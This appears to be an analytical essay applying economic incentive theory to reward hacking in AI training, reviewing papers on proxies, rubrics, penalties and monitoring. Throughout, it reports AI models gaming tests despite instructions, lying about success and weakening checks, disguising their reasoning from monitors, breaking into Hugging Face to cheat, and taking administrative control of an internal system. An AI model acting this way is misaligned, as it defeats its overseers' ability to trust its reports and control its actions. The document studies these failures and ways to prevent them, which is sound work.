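As with teachers, lowering the reward for measured work helps only if something else leads the agent to do the unmeasured work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, because the law, their reputation and their conscience add terms to the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase, and lowering the reward per box would not give it one.

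### When a partial score eventually does harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when an AI system that pursues an incomplete score must eventually make its designer worse off. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and the designer's utility rises with each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The designer gives the system a proxy, a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

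Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 and the others at 7, so utility is 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement together, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

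The loss in this example is limited because no attribute can go below zero. If utility had started at 10, the same process would have left the designer better off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome is worse than any level of utility one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes:

- For every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach it is compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while utility stays at or above that level.
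- At least one attribute that the proxy omits can fall far enough.

The first condition usually holds if each additional unit of an attribute adds less utility than the last. Raising revenue indefinitely means reducing something else indefinitely, and each such trade is worse than the one before. The condition fails if an extra unit of revenue is always worth twice as much as the well-being it displaces, because the system can then reduce well-being without limit while utility keeps rising.

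A weak incentive is not an option under the theorem, because the system always pushes the proxy as far as it will go, but the designer can intervene along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that if the system never wastes resources, the designer can gain by scoring the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and revising the list before the system has changed the world very much. If the system might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

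Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, came closer to the idea of a muted incentive. They penalised the system for departing from a harmless starting policy, and measured optimisation pressure by the weight on the proxy relative to this penalty. They proved that, under a mild condition, optimising some proxy that contains very little information about the designer's wishes can beat the starting policy if the pressure is low enough. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but not how to find them.

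Marklund and colleagues also argue that a proxy safe enough for a very capable system would need a prohibitive amount of information. Their lower bound, in bits, is

D / p

where p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring about any one outcome. D grows with the gap between the value the designer requires and the value that pursuing an arbitrary goal would produce. If the required value is 0.5, the figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. A designer could easily supply that much. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer than this, as Marklund and colleagues believe they are. They suggest that describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to describe millions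 or billions of outcomes.

### Dividing a fixed budget among many qualities

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses the multitask model most directly. A piece of work has N qualities, and the evaluation measures K of them. The system has a fixed computation budget, B, and devotes eᵢ of it to quality i, which produces gᵢ(eᵢ) units of that quality, with diminishing returns. Each unit is worth wᵢ to the designer.

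The system behaves as if it gave each quality an effective weight:

scored qualities: vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unscored qualities: vᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the weight the evaluation gives to quality i, and no longer stands for risk aversion. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, indicates how much the score drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's own values. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing what the system does with and without evaluation. The (1 − λ)wᵢ term resembles the work a teacher or contractor does without extra pay.

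Wang and Huang proved that the system always spends too little on unscored qualities. A short version of the proof assumes that every quality gets some effort. Let Eᵢ be the first-best effort on quality i. At the first-best, the last unit of effort is worth the same on every quality, so that wᵢgᵢ′(Eᵢ) equals some number M for all of them. The system equalises its own marginal values instead, so that vᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ) equals some number m. Dividing one condition by the other gives

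**gᵢ′(eᵢ) / gᵢ′(Eᵢ) = (m/M) / Dᵢ, where Dᵢ = vᵢ/wᵢ**

Because returns diminish, gᵢ′ falls as effort rises. A quality therefore gets more than its first-best effort if Dᵢ is above m/M, and less if Dᵢ is below it.

Every unscored quality gets less than its first-best effort. All unscored qualities have the same D, 1 − λ, and every scored quality has a higher one. If one unscored quality got at least its first-best effort, its D would be at least m/M. Every other unscored quality would then also get at least its first-best effort, every scored quality would get more than its first-best effort, and total effort would exceed the budget.

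The proof works only if some valuable quality has no effect on the score. Wang and Huang derive this condition from an axiom that any evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work it evaluates, but the axiom is not enough, because a single number can depend on every quality. If a grader's overall score gave each quality its true weight, the system would divide its effort perfectly even though the score has only one dimension, as an agent does under a congruent measure. Wang and Huang reply that a system with only one score can improve in only one direction, but that does no harm if the direction is right. Real graders surely do miss some valuable qualities, though that does not follow from the axioms, so the result probably applies widely.

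### Checking the distortion index

Wang and Huang call Dᵢ the distortion index and propose calculating it before releasing a system. The designer would ask experts how much each quality is worth, and find the evaluation's weights by testing how the score responds to small changes in each quality. For instance, if longer answers score higher but users prefer short ones, the designer should expect long-winded answers.

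When all qualities have the same production function, a scored quality gets too much effort if its index is above m/M and too little if it is below. Their Corollary 1 incorrectly gives the threshold as 1. Suppose the coding assistant's programs have two qualities, passing tests and being readable, each worth 1 per unit, and only passing tests affects the score. Let g(e) = √e and λ = ½. The table gives the results for several weights on passing tests.

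| Weight on tests, r | Index for tests | Correct threshold, m/M | Share of effort on tests | Value, as share of first-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 100% |
| ½ | 0.75 | 0.64 | 69% | 98% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 90% | 89% |

When r is ½, the index for tests is 0.75, so the corollary implies that the assistant will put too little effort into passing them. But it puts 69% of its effort into tests, compared with a first-best share of 50%. The effort budget is fixed, so effort withdrawn from readability, whose index is only 0.50, must go to another quality.

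The corollary can also fail in the other direction. Suppose three qualities are equally valuable, the first two have weights of 1.2 and 9, and the third isn't scored. The first has an index of 1.1, but it gets less than 5% of the effort instead of one-third, because nearly all the rest goes to the second.

A designer can correct the mistake by comparing the indices with each other. The threshold always lies between the lowest and the highest, so the quality with the highest index gets too much effort and the one with the lowest gets too little. This correction strengthens Wang and Huang's example of sycophancy, a system's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. They suppose that a reward model overvalues satisfaction relative to accuracy. If those are the only two qualities, satisfaction has the higher index, so the system will put too much effort into it even if that index is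 not above 1.

The index is less useful for finding which omissions matter most. Every unscored quality has an index of 1 − λ, whether trivial or vital, and a designer cannot ask experts to value a quality that nobody has thought of.

The last column of the table is the cosine of the angle between the effective weights and the true weights, which Baker proposed as a measure of congruity. With this production function, the cosine equals the share of value. In the earlier model of a distorted measure, the share was the square of the cosine.

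### Whether more tools mean more distortion

Many AI systems now use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Wang and Huang argue that each tool adds at least one quality to check, and that many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the system passes the results of a search correctly to a spreadsheet. With T tools, if a fraction α of the pairs interact, the number of qualities is at least

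T + αT(T − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of tools. A designer whose spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that will score a shrinking share of the qualities. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that checking each quality costs some minimum amount.

Wang and Huang's model does not imply their conclusion that distortion must get worse as coverage shrinks. Suppose one pair in five interacts, the designer scores one quality for each tool, all qualities are equally valuable, and g and λ are as before. The last two columns of the table give the share of first-best value that the designer gets under two assumptions about the evaluation's weights.

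| Tools | Qualities | Share scored | Value if each scored quality has a weight of 1 | Value if scored weights add up to the value of all qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 95% | 90% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 97% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 99.5% | 20% |

If the weights stay at 1, the loss almost disappears as coverage shrinks. The system puts too much effort into the few scored qualities, but they are such a small part of the job that it still divides most of its effort well. If the scored qualities instead stand in for the whole job, each one's weight grows as coverage shrinks, and the distortion gets much worse. The second assumption seems closer to practice when a designer trains a system on a single pass-or-fail test of a long task. So Wang and Huang's conclusion may be right for many systems, but it depends on how the reward grows with the job.

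One proposed test is to give the same model more tools and check whether the unscored qualities get worse. This could mislead because, if the computation budget is fixed, adding tools spreads it over more qualities, so each would tend to get worse even if the system's objective matched the designer's values exactly. A better test would also include a system trained without the score, or would increase computation along with the number of tools.

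Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start using some of its computation to make its work harder to evaluate. Improving the evaluation might then achieve little, and a more capable system could leave the designer worse off. They say they have not proved this.

### Restoring the trade-off in the strength of the reward

Oddly, the designer in the coding example does best by setting r to zero, because the assistant then divides its effort perfectly and still uses the whole budget. Wang and Huang fix total effort, which removes Holmstrom and Milgrom's trade-off between how much work the agent does and how well it divides that work. Their model therefore cannot explain why a designer would reward anything. They also treat λ as given, although any values a system shares with the designer presumably come from training.

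The trade-off returns if the assistant can choose how much computation to use. Suppose total computation of T (no longer the number of tools) costs ½T², which the designer deducts from the assistant's reward. The assistant bears the full cost but, at λ = ½, values quality for its own sake only half as much as the designer does. With no reward for passing tests, it therefore uses too little computation (0.50 units), and the surplus is 0.875. At r = ½ it uses 0.59 units and the surplus rises to 0.890, even though 69% of the computation now goes into passing tests. At r = 1 it uses 0.68 units but divides them so poorly that the surplus falls back to 0.875. A moderate reward is best, as in the standard model.

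*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) keeps both the cost of effort and the cost of risk by treating an AI company as the agent. The principal designs a benchmark, a published set of test items that developers compete to do well on, and chooses how much each item counts. The company dislikes risk because a training run may not pay off. If the items are independent, the best weight on an item that is worth w to society is

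w × m / (m + rσ²)

where m is the improvement that the company would achieve for each unit of weight, σ² is the noise, and r is risk aversion again. Important items should therefore count for less if their results are noisy, or if the company can do little to improve them. This is the same adjustment that an employer makes when choosing a rate from the results of a trial.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), the principal is a firm's owner, who cannot change the AI agent's reward and can choose only how much of the firm's capacity to delegate to it. The agent values the firm's profit but also a score from an unauthorised task. It diverts capacity to that task until one more unit would reduce expected income by as much as it adds to the score, as the equal compensation principle implies. The owner knows the agent will do this.

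### Rewarding an answer more than it is worth

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a leader–follower game, in which a designer commits to a reward and a language model responds to it. Designers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, to keep the answers fluent. The penalty acts somewhat like a cost of effort, because it makes the model less likely to change its behaviour.

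In the paper's example, the original model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With a penalty of standard strength, each extra point of reward for the neutral answer multiplies its odds by about 2.7. If the designer uses the user's values as rewards, the model gives the neutral answer only 23% of the time, and the user's average utility is 1.23. If the designer instead sets the rewards at 0 for the left-leaning answer and 3 for the neutral one, the neutral share rises to 69% and average utility to 1.69.

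Exaggeration helps the designer because the designer in this model does not subtract the penalty from the user's utility. If the designer did, the true values would be the best rewards, just as the full value of the work is the best rate for a risk-neutral agent with one task. Wang and colleagues limit the exaggeration by capping the reward instead. They proved that the best reward under a cap gives the maximum to every answer whose utility is above the average that the user ends up with, and nothing to answers below it.

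This is a target bonus, but the usual objection to target bonuses doesn't apply because a model that gives a single answer has nothing to delay. A sharp threshold was still too sensitive to small differences between answers, so Wang and colleagues used a smoothed version in their experiments. The smoothed version earned the highest average reward in all four of their main settings. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated its answers better than or tied with those from the unshaped reward in about 67% of comparisons.

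The game has only one true utility, which the designer can measure, so it is not a multitask model. But Wang and colleagues need the cap because of a multitask problem. Very large rewards can produce incoherent answers that still score well, so the score omits some valuable quality.

### Combining the work of several copies

A designer can also run several copies of a model with different instructions and combine their outputs. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, asked when this achieves what one copy could not. In their model, the designer can reward only broad features of an output, and each copy has a budget of computation. A larger budget, like a higher rate on a single measure, produces more output but does not give the designer new proportions to choose from.

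Suppose the designer wants a reading list of specialist papers in both economics and computer science, but can ask only for relevance to each field. A specialist paper adds 1 to the score for its own field, while a general survey adds 0.7 to both. One specialist paper from each field gives a score of 1 in both fields, while two surveys give 1.4 in both. Whatever weights the designer chooses, a single copy will never include both kinds of specialist paper, because replacing one of each with two surveys would always score higher. If the designer asks one copy only for economics and another only for computer science, each will choose specialist papers, and the designer can combine the two lists.

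Each copy of a model can have its own reward, which is the advantage Corts found in giving selling to one person and customer care to another. The main disadvantage of Corts's teams was having to compensate members for bearing risk, which the copies don't require.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan call this mechanism support expansion, because the combined output contains kinds of work that no single copy would produce together. They identify two other mechanisms. First, combining outputs can produce something beyond the ability of any one copy. If every copy invents some references, for example, keeping only those that appear on two lists may remove most of the invented ones. Second, combining can turn outputs at the limits of what a copy can do into a more moderate mixture that no single reward would produce. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan proved that combining outputs helps only if it uses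 at least one of the three mechanisms, though using one does not guarantee an improvement. They constructed examples of each mechanism in a small experiment on generating reference lists with three OpenAI models.

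## Which remedies carry over to AI systems

The remedies in the multitask model depend on the agent's cost of effort, dislike of risk and freedom to refuse the job. An employer changes what a person gains from each action, whereas the designer of an AI system changes the system itself. Whether the remedies carry over depends on whether a trained system has anything equivalent to those three features.

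### How a trained system differs from an employee

A school that withdraws a bonus for test scores removes the teachers' reason to drill, because pay doesn't change a worker's tastes. Training does change an AI system's dispositions, so the effects of a training reward can outlast it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how OpenAI gave a model a "nerdy" personality using a reward model that happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then trained newer models on the outputs, and several of them became fixated on creatures too.

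Learning to hack rewards can also change how an AI system behaves elsewhere. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that models that learned to do this became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. In the multitask model, by contrast, gaming affects the agent's other work only by using up time or energy. Designers have a remedy for this spread that employers lack, called inoculation prompting. During training, they tell the system that hacking is acceptable, so that when it hacks, it is at least following instructions. This reduced the wider misbehaviour, though later work found gaps in the remedy and nobody understands well why it works.

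An AI system cannot refuse the job, so the designer does not have to compensate it for effort or risk. Computation still costs money, but otherwise the only reason to weaken a reward is that a strong one distorts behaviour.

The disutility of effort has no settled counterpart in AI systems. Wang and Huang replace it with a fixed computation budget and assume only that the system behaves as if it were maximising something. They suggest testing this assumption by varying the budget and the amount of computation each quality requires. The system would fail the test if it chose allocation A when B was also within budget, and later chose B when A would have required less computation.

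Researchers can also build a cost of effort into an experiment. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses Holmström's 1982 model of teams, in which a member who receives a quarter of the team's output will not do work that adds 10 to it at a personal cost of 3, because the member gets back only 2.5. The paper varies the members' shares to test whether language models stop working where the theory predicts. This can show how a model responds to a cost set by the rules of a game, but not whether ordinary training gives the model a cost of effort of its own.

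Designers can inspect a grader more closely than most employers can inspect a performance measure, so Wang and Huang could propose calculating their distortion index before release. Designers can sometimes inspect the agent too, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it helps to detect hacking. But making this monitoring part of the training reward turns the written reasoning into another performance measure, and Rogero reports that when developers did this, models could learn to disguise their reasoning and keep hacking.

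### Hacking despite instructions

Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage assumes that an agent with no reason to favour either task will divide the work as instructed. In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR tested whether instructions would stop a model from reward hacking. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Asks the model to keep to the kind of solution the designer had in mind | 95% |
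| Asks it not to cheat | 80% |
| Asks it not to reward hack | 70% |
| Explains that the work will help Alzheimer's research and asks for no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the instructions lowered the rate by more than 10 percentage points. The multitask model predicts this for an agent that is not indifferent, since a request cannot outweigh even a small reward for doing something else. The AI model may also not have treated its exploit as cheating. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman thinks this suggests that models often treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

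Models vary a good deal in how much they reward hack. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in scenarios adapted partly from METR's. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often against instructions, while Claude Opus 4 hacked less than Claude 3.7.

Reward hacking persists in newer models. METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. The software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark, and the audit classed 63% of the successes as finding a known solution instead of working one out. Both figures come from tests, and serious cases seem much rarer in ordinary use. The research organisation Transluce checked real coding sessions for models that lied about their success or weakened checks on their work, and classed nearly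 2% of sessions as severe. Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often, though they do so in more sophisticated ways.

### Other formal accounts of the problem

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) models this problem outside economics. It calls a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less.

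The second proxy is safe only because the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it. If it can clean a room on some days and not others, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic every day scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose any mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or gives all behaviour the same score. These two cases correspond to a congruent measure and a fixed wage in the multitask model.

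This definition does not distinguish a measure that keeps 80% of the possible surplus from one that keeps 25%. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy may not lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares a trained system with a base policy, such as the system's behaviour before it was optimised for the proxy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising it counts as hacking if the true reward ends up lower than under that policy. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys while cars drive as people do. A system trained to raise average speed blocked the slip roads, so that motorway traffic moved freely while other cars waited indefinitely. Like the fixed wage in the multitask model, the base policy is the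 alternative that a reward has to beat.

Other accounts begin with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. Most of them have a rough counterpart in the multitask model:

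| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects lucky errors | Noise |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal only within the usual range | None while responses stay proportional to the rate |
| Causal | Something else raises both the measure and the goal, so raising one need not raise the other | Past correlation due to shared noise |
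| Adversarial | The agent manipulates the measure | Gaming |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal mechanism. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better. The paper leaves out the adversarial mechanism because its models were too weak to use it, and warns that its results might not hold for models that could.

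*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from optimizing a proxy depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Suppose a designer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and scoring error are both normally distributed and equally variable, an answer's quality is expected to exceed the average by half as much as its score does, so a wider search keeps helping. But suppose one answer in a thousand triggers a fault that gives it an enormous score. The highest-scoring of 10 answers will be faulty about 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 almost always. If faulty answers are of average quality, searching 10,000 answers does little better than picking one at random, and if they are harmful, it does worse.

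Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a condition to show that an incomplete score must eventually do harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that this condition fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly do harm in such cases. Neth's alternative condition is that some quality the score omits is currently above its minimum, and that any outcome with that quality at its minimum would be worse than the present. This is a milder version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that a home contractor's work is worth nothing if done without any care.

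The multitask model is the closest analogue when a system divides limited computation among qualities it already knows how to produce. It is also the only one of these accounts that covers the strength of rewards, the choice of measures and the design of jobs together. Laidlaw and colleagues' account is more useful for deciding how far to optimise, because it does not require a cost of effort. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's account fits better when a system searches widely and comes across a rare exploit.

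### What the principal is assumed to know

For a more general reason, principal–agent theory may not help much in understanding AI risk. In nearly all of its models, the principal knows every action open to the agent and is unsure only which one the agent took. People who worry about advanced AI mostly fear harmful actions that nobody thought of. An economist can add such an action to a model, but the harm then follows from the assumption, so the model provides no evidence on how likely it is.

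The theory also offers little insight into agents more intelligent than their principals, and it usually assumes that someone can enforce the contract. Its conclusions can change with small details of the model, as with Bond and Gomes's fragile contracts. Carroll's model allows for unknown actions, but only with a reward based on what the principal really values, and designers lack such a reward.

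An incident in July 2026 made this objection more persuasive. Rogero recounts that OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a repository for AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set. A designer listing the tasks a system might divide its effort between would be unlikely to have included such a break-in.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, defend applying the theory to systems in which one model delegates work to others. Each of the other models reads text that the supervising model does not see, and may have goals of its own. Rauba and colleagues argue that economists already have names and remedies for the covert pursuit of such goals, which AI researchers call scheming. In their main example, a gold-mining company offers a miner a $100 bonus for a good result. The miner works hard,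 and expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433.

The bonus works because the miner wants money, and it is much less clear what a designer could offer a model. The theory describes the problem well but does not cover unforeseen actions, and only experiments can show whether a particular remedy works.

### Limits on optimisation

The nearest counterpart to a weak incentive is a limit on how far training can push the score, such as the common penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour (a drift penalty). Laidlaw and colleagues proved that staying close to the base policy limits the possible harm:

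**gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]**

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and χ² measures how far behaviour has moved from that policy. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25, the term to subtract is 0.3, and a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. If χ² rises to 1, the proxy must gain more than 0.6 to guarantee any true improvement.

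The kind of drift the designer penalises also matters. In a simulation of diabetes care, a system that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised changes in the situations a system reached as well as in its actions. The table gives the true reward in three simulators, and numbers closer to zero are better.

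| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Diabetes care (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, standard penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training without a penalty did great harm in all three settings. The broader penalty prevented the harm and achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and diabetes care, but only 11% in pandemic policy. These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which a designer could not identify without measuring the true reward.

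The multitask model predicts that a limit should help when the measure is poor and do some harm when it is good. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compare these cases directly in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two small language models on school mathematics problems with two kinds of grader. One checked the final answer by a fixed rule, and the other was a small language model that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test problems the trained models solved.

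| Limit on training | Rule, smaller model | Rule, larger model | Judge, smaller model | Judge, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Drift penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | **56.2%** | **75.7%** | **41.0%** | **67.8%** |

The drift penalty behaved much as predicted. With the accurate rule, it lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made little difference to the larger one. With the unreliable judge, it prevented a collapse in the larger model, which had solved 37.5% of the problems before training and almost none after training without the penalty. Models had learned to get marks from the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and formatting tags.

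The gradient penalty did better in every column, and it has no obvious counterpart in pay. It discourages solutions where slightly changing the model would change the score a lot, on the theory that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the score. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could make hacking worse if a grader gave high scores to a broad region of wrong answers. The models were very small by current standards, and the larger one's results come from single runs.

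Even an exact grader can lead a system to neglect part of the job. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics without a limit, its accuracy on the easiest questions rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000, while its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. The live-chat staff responded to their bonus in the same way when they neglected nearly hopeless cases. With the gradient penalty, the model's accuracy improved on both the easiest and hardest questions.

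Early stopping is a cruder limit. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a rule that ends training after the score on an outside evaluation falls several times in a row, and keeps the best version so far. In a simulation, the rule mistakenly stopped 1.5% of healthy training runs. Neth considers a similar policy the most plausible remedy for proxy failure, because the designer needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse. But the policy depends on someone being able to tell, and on the system letting people switch it off.

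### Broader and better grading

In Ackermann and colleagues' results, a better measure helped the larger model more than a weaker incentive did. Replacing the judge with the rule raised the model's accuracy from 1.9% to 72.9%, while keeping the judge and adding a drift penalty raised it only to 55.5%. If an exact check is practical, a designer should usually adopt it before limiting training.

Most open-ended work has no exact check, so designers often grade it with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model marks one by one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the grading model's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise matters less for an AI system than for an employee, because a system that learns from many answers can average it out and needs no compensation for risk. Bias, such as a preference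 for long answers, does not average out. The theory of distorted measures therefore carries over to AI systems much better than the theory of risk.

Adding criteria helps only if the new ones catch something the existing ones miss, and a single judge may bring the same bias to all of them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes DR Tulu, a system that writes new negative rules during training as exploits appear. This resembles the Department of Labor's revisions of its training standards, but the cycle is far shorter. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts.

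Rogero reports general agreement that harder-to-exploit tests reduce hacking, but also that agents often look for workarounds. When developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, where the agents could find solutions, the agents tried other commands to get past the block.

### Separate models and separate graders

Using separate models or graders helps only if they are independent. Suppose each of three graders has a 10% chance of accepting a given exploit. All three will accept it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but they may all accept it 10% of the time if they are copies of one model. Neth adds that even a varied set of proxies can omit the same important quality.

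A second grader is also useful as a check that does not affect the reward. In an experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family marked the system's answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's scores rise relative to the second judge's, the system is probably learning to score well with the training judge rather than to give better answers. A constant bias in either judge could not cause this change, because it would be present from the start. Like Courty and Marschke's test of the job training programme, this method looks for a change in the relationship between a measure and the goal. It would stop working if the designer began to reward the system for the second judge's scores as well.

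There is less evidence on dividing the work itself. In Corts's teams, two people shared a measure but had no chance to plan together. Rogero describes how OpenAI models exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages and coordinate, and later to gain administrative control. Designers who rely on separating tasks must therefore also prevent communication between the models.

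### Random weights

A coin toss between two pay schedules can persuade a risk-averse person to work on both tasks. It does nothing to a system that maximises expected reward. Suppose an output scores s₁, …, sₙ on n criteria, and the designer draws the weights w₁, …, wₙ at random without regard to the output. Then

**E[w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ] = E[w₁]s₁ + … + E[wₙ]sₙ**

where E means the average over all the weights the designer might draw. The system should therefore do exactly what it would do if the designer announced the average weights. In Ederer and colleagues' scheme, the average weight is the same for both tasks, so the system would put all its effort into the easier one.

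The argument fails if the system behaves as though it disliked risk. A designer could cause this by rewarding the square root of the weighted score. It also fails if the weights depend on the output, or if the system can learn the weights before it acts, in which case it will work on the tasks with the most weight.

*Rubric Dropout* proposes something close to random weights, removing some of the rubric's criteria at random at each training step. Suppose three criteria have weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the designer drops one at random and rescales the other two to add up to 100%. The average weights become 44%, 28% and 28%, so by the formula this amounts to a fixed rubric with slightly different weights.

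If the method reduces hacking, it must do so through the learning process. A judge may score a criterion differently when it is given fewer of the others, or a changing reward may make exploits that depend on a particular combination of criteria slower to learn. Some training methods also rescale the rewards within each group of answers, which the formula does not cover.

Basing the reward on the lower of two scores works even if the AI system is not risk-averse. Suppose one program scores 1 for style and 0 for working correctly, while another scores 0.45 on both. With random weights that average one-half, the first earns more on average, 0.5 against 0.45. If the reward is the lower score, the first earns nothing and the second earns 0.45. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a similar idea in StitchCUDA, a system that combines rubric scores with a reward for code that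 runs correctly, so that code that merely looks good earns no net reward.
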